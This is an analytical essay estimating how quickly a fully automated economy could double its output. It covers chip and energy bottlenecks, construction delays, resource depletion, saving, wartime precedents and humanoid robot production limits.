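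In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a Samsung engineer argues that chip production could be a bottleneck. A leading-edge chip factory costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. It needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine costs about $300 million and takes seven to nine months to assemble and set up in the factory. A silicon wafer can take months to go through thousands of processing steps, and engineers need many such runs to find out why chips fail. The engineer also expects little benefit from humanoid robots, since chip factories are already automated except for maintenance and repair.

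The engineer estimates that production capacity for advanced chips would grow by 14% a year over the next two to three years, or by 17–18% with capable robots and AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. At 18%, capacity doubles in a little over four years. Binder's central growth rate of 0.56 corresponds to 75% a year.

The engineer calls this figure a guess and is more confident about the list of obstacles. The essay is inconsistent about ASML's current output, giving it as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. More importantly, it covers a few years of growth from the present size of ASML and its suppliers, whereas Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow after it had expanded the industries it needs most. A machine that takes nine months to assemble and install does not limit growth to 18% a year if suppliers can build many more assembly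 halls. The months of trial and error matter most for new generations of chips. An economy with fixed technology could copy factories that already work, though it would still have to test each copy.

Current expansion plans are faster than the engineer's forecast but well short of what Binder's model requires. ASML plans to increase its capacity for EUV machines and for an older type of lithography machine by about 30% in 2027, according to Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investor newsletter. That is one company's plan, based on human workers and today's demand, so it doesn't show how fast an automated industry could expand. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, emphasizes shortages of skilled people as the limit on expansion up to 2034. Full automation would remove that limit but would not shorten the time a wafer spends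 in processing.

Binder has since addressed part of the problem in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, which gives each industry its own construction delays and includes extra time to bring chip factories into full operation and a 90-day production cycle for advanced chips. With plants running around the clock, the economy still grows at 0.68 a year. But Binder assumes that AI would cut both the production cycle and the start-up time to about a third, and the engineer doubts that such reductions are possible.

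Existing chips would support some of the early growth. At 130 workers per server, replacing 100 million workers takes about 770,000 servers, or six million AI chips. If companies already owned ten times that many chips when full automation arrived, the machine workforce could double three times before chip production had to keep up, unless the owners preferred to use them for something else, such as AI research. If each worker needed ten times as much computing, those chips would cover only the first 100 million workers, and chip production would limit growth from the start.

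## Adjusting for construction delays, scarce resources and consumption

The input-output estimate of about a year leaves out three things that would slow an automated economy's growth. Factories take time to build, mines and oil wells get poorer as companies deplete them, and people consume part of what the economy produces. *The AI Industrial Explosion* corrects for each of these, mostly for an economy that runs its plants around the clock with normal downtime, which the Census Bureau calls emergency utilization. Before these corrections, and with central estimates for the cost of robots and computing, that economy would grow at a rate of 0.79 a year, doubling every ten and a half months.

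### Construction delays

Suppose an economy has only one kind of machine. Each machine makes a new machines a year, after replacing worn-out ones, and a new machine starts work L years after the economy produces it. The machines that start work today therefore come from the smaller stock of L years ago. If the stock grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller then by a factor of exp(−g × L), so

g = a × exp(−g × L).

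Because g appears on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value, put it into the right side and repeat with the result. For a = 0.8 and a one-year delay, a first guess of 0.8 gives 0.36, then 0.56, then 0.46, and the results settle at 0.49. The delay lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to 17.

Doubling a to 1.6 raises growth only to about 0.75, and multiplying it by ten, to 8, raises it only to 1.6. More productive machines make the economy grow faster, but the faster it grows, the more output is lost to each month of waiting. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, a one-year delay hardly matters.

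Binder applies the same idea to the full tables. Each industry's requirement for a capital good rises by a factor of exp(g × delay), and a computer repeats the calculation until the resulting growth rate matches the g used in that factor. Official capital values already include some of the cost of waiting, since investors charge interest during construction. But at 5% interest, a two-year wait adds only about 10%, far less than the adjustment needed for an economy that could double in a year.

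The next table gives the resulting growth rates, with separate delays for structures and equipment, which each make up about half of the capital.

| Equipment delay | No structure delay | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

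Growth depends on how long materials wait, on average, before a factory opens. This is about half the construction time, because builders pour the foundations at the start but install the last fittings just before opening. Factories usually take one to two years to build, so the average wait is six months to a year. With that wait and a five-week delay for equipment, growth is 0.59 to 0.66. Binder thinks robot crews could finish factories in three to six months, which would keep growth at 0.70 or slightly above. Start-up time adds to the average wait in full, because it delays all of a plant's capital. If a factory takes a year to build and another six months to reach full operation, its average wait is a year.

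Permits could add further delay. In New York and San Francisco, building restrictions have pushed housing prices to several times the cost of construction. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Shulman argues that construction would move to places that allow it, as it already has to China and Dubai. His argument is good for factories but weaker for mines, which have to be built where the ore is.

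Mines are also slow to open. If the capital in a metal mine is tied up for three years on average before it produces anything, the mine effectively needs six times as much capital in an economy growing at 0.6 a year. Because metal mining is such a small industry, this would lower growth only from 0.79 to about 0.74, judging by Binder's figures for costlier mines. But mining companies would have to start building today for an economy six times larger, and few would do so unless they were confident of that growth.

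### Metals

Mining companies usually take the richest deposits first. When ore contains half as much metal, a mine has to dig up and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so Binder assumes that the capital needed per tonne rises in inverse proportion to the ore's grade. Smelting costs stay the same, because mines concentrate the ore to a standard purity before they ship it.

Among the bulk metals, copper poses the most serious problem. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would take roughly another 800 million tonnes, as much as people have mined so far. By then, mines would be working ore with about 0.37% copper and would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it takes 100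 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Binder makes similar estimates for other metals and for fuels. The table gives the capital needed per unit extracted, as a multiple of today's.

| Resource | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium (a rare earth) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Coal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
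| Natural gas | 1.3 | 2 | 3–4 |
| Oil | 2 | not possible | not possible |

The last figure for copper looks optimistic. A tenfold economy would need about 7 billion more tonnes, and geologists estimate total resources at 5–6 billion, including undiscovered deposits. Binder also doubts that the trend holds that far. But aluminum, which makes up about 8% of the earth's crust, can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminum wire needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminum.

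Iron matters far more because the growing economy is made largely of steel. Iron ores contain about 30% to 65% iron, so the poorest ores require only about twice as much rock as the richest for the same amount of iron.

Rare earths are plentiful in total, but they occur together in fixed proportions. Dysprosium, which keeps the magnets in electric motors strong at high temperatures, is a small part of the mix. To get enough of it, companies might have to mine 50 to 100 times its weight in rare earths and stockpile or throw away most of the rest. Motor makers could switch to ferrite magnets, but these store about a tenth as much magnetic energy per unit of volume.

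Altogether, poorer metal ores lower growth by only about 0.02 a year. That estimate seems right for the first few doublings. After that, it depends on whether manufacturers can switch materials, at least for copper.

### Oil and its replacements

Unlike copper, which stays in use, most oil is burned. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building today's capital took about 500 billion barrels. Doubling that capital would take 700–1,000 billion, including oil burned for other purposes in the meantime. A fourfold expansion would use up nearly all the remaining oil, and an economy that doubles every year would expand that much in two years.

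Companies can make liquid fuel from coal or natural gas, so running out of oil would not by itself stop growth. People have used only 16% of the world's recoverable gas, and there is enough coal for a much larger economy than today's. But burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate. The alternative is to replace fuels with electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants.

To estimate the cost, Binder replaces every three units of energy from fuel with one unit of electricity, which raises electricity demand by 42%. He takes the cost of each kind of power plant from projections by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory and works out which industries would have to make the parts.

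| Energy supply | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's cost | 0.79 | 0.88 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear power, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of storage, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Solar with four hours of storage, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 years |

The 2030 figures assume that equipment gets cheaper, although Binder otherwise holds technology fixed. He is more consistent in his essay for general readers, where he writes that electrifying at today's production costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

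The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains why energy has such a large effect. If solar panels supply all the power, the electricity industry needs 1.6 years to produce as much electricity as it takes to build a second electricity industry, counting all its suppliers. An economy that runs on solar power therefore can't grow faster than 1/1.6, or about 0.64 a year, however quickly it makes everything else. The equivalent time for machine tools is only a month. Electricity would be the slowest part of a solar-powered economy, at least until engineers developed solar systems that need much less material.

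Even these growth rates are probably too high. The three-to-one ratio suits engines, which waste about two-thirds of their fuel. Furnaces waste much less, so switching to electric ones saves less energy, and the growing economy needs furnaces to make a lot of steel and cement.

Four hours of storage is also far too little to keep factories running through the night, let alone through a week of cloud. Binder acknowledges that a real grid would need storage and backup that his model leaves out. At 2030 costs, the model gives a growth rate of 0.68 per year for solar power without storage and 0.45 with four hours of storage. If each additional four hours took as much capital as the first four, twelve hours would reduce growth to about 0.27, a doubling time of 2.6 years. Wind power would reduce the need for storage. Running some factories only by day would too, but leaving them idle at night would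 also slow growth.

Nuclear plants avoid the storage problem but take a long time to build. If a reactor takes six years to build, the capital invested in it waits an average of three years before the plant starts operating. At a growth rate of 0.4, this delay effectively more than triples the capital needed, and the 0.50 in the table doesn't include that increase.

### Expensive land and raw materials

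Some critics expect land and raw materials to become very expensive as robots become cheap. Robots need sites, ore and energy, so their owners will bid more for them as the number of robots grows. These critics think it is a mistake to focus on how fast machines can copy themselves, because the shortage would move from workers to land and materials.

The prediction about prices is probably right, but high prices alone don't stop physical growth. A company that pays ten times as much rent for a site can still build the same factory there. The extra money goes to the landowner, and growth slows only if the landowner spends it on consumption instead of investing it. A physical shortage is different because paying more can't create more land.

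The Industrial Revolution is a precedent for escaping such a shortage. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research on the period after 1750, when population, wages and capital all grew quickly. Land rents would have soared if production had continued to depend on land as before, but they stayed almost flat, probably because coal and steam power replaced firewood, animal feed and other energy grown on land. The example is encouraging but imperfect, because a switch from coal to solar power would make energy depend on land again.

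The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues more broadly that the kinds of resources now in use could not support 30 times today's GDP. This is clearly true of oil and may be true of copper, but it is not true of iron or aluminum. Thirty-fold growth is also nearly five doublings, so the objection allows several years of very fast growth before the economy has to switch to other resources.

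Sunlight sets a much higher limit. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Shulman says the solar energy reaching the earth is thousands of times human energy use. Capturing 5–10% of it would allow energy use to grow roughly a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings.

### How much people would reinvest

The growth rates so far assume that people reinvest everything beyond what it takes to replace worn-out capital. In practice they will consume some of it. Economists usually estimate how much with a model that, according to Johns Hopkins University's *The Ramsey/Cass-Koopmans (RCK) Model*, began with work by Frank Ramsey in 1928 and took its present form in 1965. It imagines a single planner who chooses between consuming now and investing to consume more later. The best steady growth rate is

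g = (R − ρ) / η,

where R is the maximum growth rate, which is also the return on investment. The discount rate ρ measures how much less the planner cares about well-being a year later. The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the consumption, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

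Binder's results correspond to a discount rate ρ of about 0.10 and an η of 1.5. With these values and an R of 0.59, growth is about 0.32, and people reinvest roughly 55% of their net output. A discount rate of 10% is high, since it makes well-being ten years from now count for about a third as much as well-being today. Binder considers high rates because people might fear a catastrophe or political collapse. With a discount rate of 1% and an η of 1.35, the average answer in a survey of economists, growth would be 0.43 and the doubling time 1.6 years.

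A simpler approach is to choose a savings rate directly. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services people receive. This estimate seems to leave out delays and depletion, and including them lengthens the doubling time to about 28 months.

Little evidence supports any of these choices. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder concedes that there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in an economy changing so quickly. An arms race would push saving up, while attractive new consumer goods would push it down.

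Growth also depends on who saves. *Automation, stagnation, and the implications of a robot tax* replaces the single planner with overlapping generations, who save out of their wages when young and live on their savings when old. In this model, automation removes the need for workers, as in the estimates above, but does not produce long-run growth. The paper attributes this to falling wages, which are the model's only source of investment.

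That is a serious warning about models with a single planner, though the assumption behind it is extreme. Growth would fail in this way only if owners spent nearly all their income. Companies already pay for much of their investment out of profits, and the owners of a robot factory that earns 60% a year would have a strong incentive to build another. Governments could also subsidize saving. Steigum (2011), in *Robotics and Growth*, studied robots in a model with optimal saving and found that such a subsidy could raise the growth rate permanently. In standard models with a fixed workforce, more saving makes people richer but speeds up growth only temporarily.

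### Whether anyone would want so much output

Many people doubt that customers would buy twice as much every year or two. A family has little use for a tenth car, and companies don't build factories for goods they can't sell.

At first, though, most of the output would be machinery, metals and buildings, which companies buy to expand. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk, goes further and says the economy could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines". That is physically possible, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, since investors normally build factories expecting that somebody will eventually want the products.

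Unmet needs are a better explanation of where the output from the first few doublings would go. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is over three doublings, or about seven years at 2.2 years each. But poor people might not be able to pay for these goods, since many would also have lost their wages.

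After that, growth would depend more on new kinds of goods and on rivalry between states. If two countries start equal with a maximum growth rate of 0.80, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have more than twice the output of the second after two years. A government that fears its rivals may want more factories even when its citizens have all the goods they want. Demand therefore seems unlikely to stop the first three doublings, but demand beyond those is much harder to predict.

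### The corrections together

*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the corrections one at a time. The delays are one month for equipment and six months for structures.

| Growth per year after each correction | As plants operate now | Present shifts, no idle machines | Emergency utilization | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Adding robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
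| Doubling the capital for mining and fuels | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Adding delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Saving at the modeled rate | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

At emergency utilization, the doubling time rises from 0.8 years with free labor to 1.2 years once delays are included, and to about 2.2 years at the modeled saving rate. Consumption lengthens the doubling time more than all the physical corrections combined, and is also the easiest factor for people to change.

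The correction for resources is too small for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder doubles the capital for mining and fuels and intends this to cover the switch to renewable power, but it lowers growth only to 0.70, while his own estimate for solar power with four hours of storage is 0.45. If growth started at 0.45, the same delays would reduce it to about 0.40, and the same saving rule to 0.20, a doubling time of three and a half years.

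## How long the first doubling would take from today's economy

The growth rates calculated so far apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too few machines and metals and too many consumer goods and services. A clothing factory can't produce lathes, so an automated economy would spend its first years partly on expanding the industries that make machines and metals. Growth theory is little help with this stage. Trammell and Korinek, for instance, chose to review long-run effects and leave out the transition.

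### A self-reproducing sector inside today's economy

Suppose investors set up a group of fully automated mines, factories and power plants that build more of themselves. This autonomous sector reinvests everything it produces, so its capital K grows at the steady rate g. The rest of the economy has a constant GDP of Y and adds a share s of it each year:

yearly increase in K = g × K + s × Y.

If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

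K = (s × Y / g) × (exp(g × t) − 1).

Total output has doubled once the sector produces as much as the existing economy. If a unit of yearly output requires k units of capital, this happens when K reaches k × Y, so

time to double = ln(1 + k × g / s) / g.

In the United States, k is about 3. Private investment is about 18% of GDP, and investment in structures, equipment and housing makes up about 13 percentage points of that. Most of the remaining economy makes things an autonomous sector couldn't use, so 13% is a rough upper limit for s. The table gives the years to the first doubling at two steady rates.

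| Share of GDP invested | g = 0.6 | g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 2.5% | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 15.0 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 22.7 |

At a steady rate of 0.6, cutting investment from 13% to 0.1%, a factor of 130, makes the first doubling take less than three times as long. A sector that starts with half the money is one doubling behind, and each doubling takes 1.2 years. A 130-fold cut halves the money about seven times, which adds about eight years. The steady rate matters more than the initial investment because it determines how long each doubling takes.

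Current spending on AI suggests how much investors might put into automated production. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 2.5% of American GDP. If investors put that much into automated factories and power plants every year, the first doubling would take about seven years.

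The formula has one weakness that makes the first doubling look too slow and another that makes it look too fast. First, a k of 3 describes today's economy, including its houses and offices. A sector that grows by 0.6 a year from its own production must produce at least 0.6 units of output a year per unit of capital, so its k can't be higher than 1.7. With that value, and 13% of GDP invested, the first doubling takes 3.6 years instead of 4.5. Second, the formula assumes that money can buy the right equipment from the first day. Investors would actually compete for the output of a small machinery industry, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first.

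### Planning the transition industry by industry

To account for these shortages, Binder models the transition with American tables for 71 industries, since solving it for all 398 would take too long. A planner starts with the capital each industry has today and decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capital to build for it. Plants can stand idle but can't produce more than their equipment allows. New capital has to come from the output left after production, replacement and consumption.

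The model keeps consumption of every product at today's level, so living standards don't change. Without this constraint, a planner interested only in growth would stop making food and medicine. The model also keeps foreign trade the same, so the United States has to build all the additional machinery itself.

The planner needs a goal, such as the most electricity or the most shoes at the end of the period, but the choice makes little difference. According to the turnpike theorem, which economists developed in the 1950s, the best plan over a long enough period is to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix of industries, stay with it for most of the time, and switch to the desired product only near the end. The theorem is named after the turnpike, or motorway, because on a long car journey it is worth driving out of the way to reach one.

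During the transition, industries grow at very different speeds, so the economy has no single doubling time. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Energy takes the longest of the industries that matter for growth, because it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Everything else depends on energy, so Binder uses the output of utilities to measure the whole economy. The table shows how many years that output takes to reach each multiple of today's level.

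| Energy output | Free labor, plants as they run now | Robots and computing at central cost, plants as they run now | Same cost, plants running around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The second doubling takes less than two years in every case, and the third takes close to the steady doubling time because by then the economy has nearly the right mix of industries. The simple formula gives similar results. With 13% of GDP invested and a rate of 0.6, the first three doublings are complete after 4.5, 6.2 and 7.6 years.

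Running around the clock helps so much because it immediately raises output from existing plants. American utilities use about 73% of their capacity, according to the Federal Reserve data in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, so full use would yield about a third more energy from the same plants. A real grid could not run at full capacity, because it needs spare capacity for breakdowns and hot afternoons. The 2.4-year estimate is therefore probably too short, even before adding delays.

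### Delays, saving and scrapping old capital

The next table gives the years to the first doubling of energy output, with the years to the second in brackets. All plants run around the clock, and the delay is the average time before new capital starts producing.

| Limit on the share of GDP reinvested | No delay | Half a year | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 (3.8) | 4.1 (6.0) | 5.6 (7.8) |
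| 50% | 2.6 (4.5) | 4.3 (6.6) | 5.8 (8.4) |
| 30% | 3.8 (6.6) | 5.3 (8.5) | 6.7 (over 10) |

Delays affect the first doubling more than saving does, unlike in the steady state, where consumption had the largest effect. Reinvesting more than about 70% of GDP doesn't speed up the first doubling, because machine makers and builders can't expand fast enough to use the extra resources. Consumption can't rise much at first either, because several industries already deliver everything they can spare to consumers and have to expand before they can supply more.

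With half of GDP reinvested and a half-year delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. Adding about two years to a steady doubling time therefore gives a rough estimate of how long the first doubling would take.

Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save little time. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, much of it in industries that are larger than they would be in an economy growing as fast as possible. But people are still using most of these assets, and a house contains little that a factory needs. Even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of the value, energy output would double only a few months sooner.

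### The fastest growth on record

Leaving aside recoveries from wartime destruction, no large economy has doubled in four years. China's GDP grew by about 10% a year for three decades after 1978, a rate that doubles output in a little over seven years. Small countries have grown faster after finding oil, as Guyana did recently, but they could buy their equipment from a much larger world economy.

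War economies are a closer comparison because governments redirected whole industries within a few years. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, puts American GDP at $869 billion in 1939 and $1,499 billion in 1944, in 1990 prices, a pace that would double it in 6.4 years. Tassava's account of the American war economy gives an increase from $88.6 billion to $135 billion over the same years, which implies a doubling time of 8.2 years. The gap between these estimates is not surprising, because output is hard to value consistently when factories switch from cars to tanks.

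Much of the growth came from putting idle workers and plants back to work after the Depression. In a commentary for VoxEU, the economic historian Price Fishback writes that American manufacturing reached full capacity in the second half of 1941, and that war production then increasingly displaced civilian production. Similarly, Harrison (1988) explains in *Resource mobilization for World War II* that before the war Germany could rearm with unused resources, while the Soviet Union had none to spare and had to cut household consumption.

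Productive capacity grew less than output. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* quotes an estimate that government investment raised American capacity by as much as 50%. An automated economy would have to double its capacity in about the same time.

The wars are more encouraging about how quickly an economy can change what it makes. According to Harrison, the military share of American national income rose by 31 or 32 percentage points between 1941 and 1943. The share rose by 38 points in Britain between 1939 and 1941, and by 44 points in the Soviet Union between 1940 and 1942. Construction, machinery, metals and the other main growth industries would have to gain about 50 points to reach the mix for maximum growth. The wartime shifts were somewhat easier, though, because part of the spending went on soldiers, who don't need new factories. By the last year of the war, 18%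 of the American labor force was in the military.

These figures also suggest that 13% is too low an upper limit on the share of GDP an economy can divert. If 40% of GDP went into the autonomous sector, the simple formula would give a first doubling in 2.8 years.

Holding consumption steady for a few years is also possible, at least in a war. At official prices, American consumption per person was the same in 1944 as in 1941. According to VoxEU's commentary, after corrections for shortages and poorer quality, it was below its 1940 level throughout the war. The government held consumption down by rationing goods and stopping the production of cars and most new housing. People would be less willing to accept such measures in peacetime, especially if they had just lost their jobs to machines.

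We can't use war economies to estimate how fast an automated economy would grow, because they put their extra output into weapons, which produce nothing, and they ran short of workers. American unemployment was down to 1.2% by 1944. A doubling in four or five years would be unprecedented, but the historical record doesn't rule it out, because full automation would remove the labor shortage.

### How much slower a real start could be

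Binder's planner knows from the first day how fast the economy will grow and which industries to expand. American officials in the 1940s had a clear goal and wide powers but still lost a lot of time. As Tassava describes, car companies resisted conversion because they feared losing customers to competitors that kept making cars. They converted fully only in 1942 and contributed substantially to aircraft production only in 1943. The armed forces asked for more than the economy could produce, and civilian officials needed until late 1942 to get these demands reduced and set up a working system for allocating steel, aluminum and copper.

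Private investors would have to coordinate through prices. High prices for machine tools would quickly attract new producers. But power plants and new mines would pay off only if the expected growth arrived. Investors would probably wait for evidence of that growth, which could easily delay construction by a year or two.

Binder also assumes that robots can do every job from the start. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* predicts a first phase in which AI directs human workers, before machines can reproduce without them. If the first doubling is measured from full automation, this phase could shorten it, because the economy would already have begun to make more machinery. Current investment in data centers may similarly increase the supply of electrical equipment and power in advance.

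Omitting permits and politics is more serious because they affect electricity, the industry that already takes longest to double. Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* describes a power sector used to flat growth that now faces hundreds of planned data centers, each needing more than 300 megawatts and many due in two or three years. Supply chains, a shortage of trained workers and existing regulations make it hard to keep up. Robots could solve the worker shortage but would not change the regulations.

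Like Shulman, Binder expects construction to move to places that allow it. This is a good argument that rapid growth would start somewhere, but it doesn't support a four-year estimate for the United States. A country with fewer restrictions and more heavy industry, such as China, might double first.

The planning model also leaves today's fuels in place. In the simple formula, replacing them with solar power and four hours of storage lowers the steady rate from 0.79 to 0.45 and lengthens the first doubling by 1.7 years, from 3.7 to 5.4. Adding 1.7 years to the 4.3 years estimated when half of GDP is reinvested gives about six years, and a slow start could make it seven or eight. If the economy had shifted towards machinery and power before full automation, five years would be possible. Five to eight years is therefore a more realistic estimate for the United States than four.

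Later output depends more on the steady growth rate than on exactly how long this initial period lasts. A two-year delay at the beginning postpones every later doubling by two years. But if each doubling takes two years instead of one, the economy falls another year behind every time.

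## Checking the estimate against robot production

The estimate of five to eight years for the first doubling assumes that manufacturers can make enough robots in that time. This can be tested by converting the modeled growth into a number of robots and comparing it with the number that factories and their suppliers could deliver by then. If 50 million Americans do mainly physical work (a round number, for illustration) and each robot does the work of four people, as Binder assumes, doubling the amount of that work would take 12.5 million robots. At $30,000 each, they would cost $375 billion. The five largest American technology firms spent about that much on capital in 2025, so money is not the main difficulty. Manufacturing capacity could be the main limit, since the world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots that year.

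### Yearly production and robots in use

A claim that robots are "doubling" may refer to yearly production or to the number in use. In any year,

growth of robots in use = robots made / robots in use − share retired.

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11% on the year before, and that the number in use rose by 9% to 5 million. The new robots equaled about 13% of the number in use a year earlier, so about 4% must have gone out of service. At these rates, yearly installations double in just under seven years and the number in use doubles in eight.

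If manufacturers doubled their output to 1.2 million robots a year and kept it there, the number in use would still take more than five years to double. A new product has almost no such lag. When output doubles every six months, three-quarters of all the robots ever made are less than a year old, and the number in use grows as fast as output. Growth models should be compared with the number in use, because that determines how much work robots can do.

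### Robot output in 2025

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), estimates the yearly output of five kinds of robot and its trend since 2022.

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
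| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If the humanoid trend continued, manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work. The trend is still some evidence that robot production can grow quickly, because humanoid makers have grown this fast with little investment in automated production lines.

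Four-legged robots are a better guide because companies buy them for practical jobs such as inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600. Growth can slow once a market matures, as it has for robotic arms. The IFR expects factories to install 655,000 industrial robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of only 7% a year.

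### Production after a sudden rise in demand

Robots that could do most manual jobs would attract far more buyers than today's robots do. Denain and Rivière compared how fast output of several products grew before and after a war increased demand, to see how quickly manufacturers might respond. In this table, a multiple of 2 means that output doubled in a year.

| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Speed-up |
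|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

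The paper concludes that a demand shock raises the yearly multiple by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. This range excludes the highest and lowest cases, rubber and drones, which is reasonable but leaves only four products.

Output of four-legged robots now grows 2.3-fold a year. With this speed-up it would double every five to eight months. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, Denain and Rivière give 10 to 16 months, although the same arithmetic gives about 20 months for arms at the low end. Demand for robot workers could be much larger than demand for any of these wartime products. But wartime governments could order car companies to make tanks, while a robot company would have to persuade its suppliers to expand.

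### Building and staffing factories

Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Assembling a car is mechanically similar to assembling a humanoid, so Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could take six to nine months if money were not a constraint. Ten to twelve months is more usual there, and Western countries generally need two years or more. Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford, for example, switched its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

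Binder hopes that robot crews could finish factories in three to six months. That looks less extreme given that human crews took only slightly longer to build the Shanghai plant. But the plant had only reached trial production by then, not full production, and the suppliers need new factories too.

The American company Agility has a 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory, RoboFab, that makes 150 to 500 robots a year and has a target of 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume that it could realistically make about 60% of its target. At that output per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would take 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Based on battery and car factories, they estimate that running these plants would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. That may be too low, because RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same ratio of staff to floor space,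 the 20 plants would need almost 800,000. But larger factories should need fewer people per robot, and even 800,000 is a small part of the world's manufacturing workforce.

### Gear reducers

Parts limit production more than buildings do, and the scarcest parts are precision gear reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer between the motor and the joint trades speed for force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 reducers.

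The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. They suit joints that carry heavy loads, such as those in the thighs, and each robot needs six, so that is enough for 500,000 humanoids. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, set the same limit, because the world makes 2 million a year and each robot needs four. Torque sensors and precise position sensors would run short at about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors at 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries and bearings would not limit production.

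The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but it assumes that nobody else buys reducers, so the real limit today is lower. Reducer makers can expand, though, because their work doesn't require the clean rooms or nanometer precision of chip factories. Denain and Rivière expect at least four times today's output by 2030 under current plans, and 10 to 30 times after a demand shock. The 10- to 30-fold increase would support 5 to 15 million humanoids a year, provided the designs stay simple. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators (motorized moving parts) in each hand, and if most manufacturers copied it, each robot could need three times as many reducers, but robots for warehouses and light manufacturing can often use simple grippers instead.

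### A scenario for 2030

Denain and Rivière imagine that demand surges at the end of 2027, when humanoid output has reached about 200,000 a year. Applying the wartime speed-ups gives 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their final estimates are lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for reducers. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

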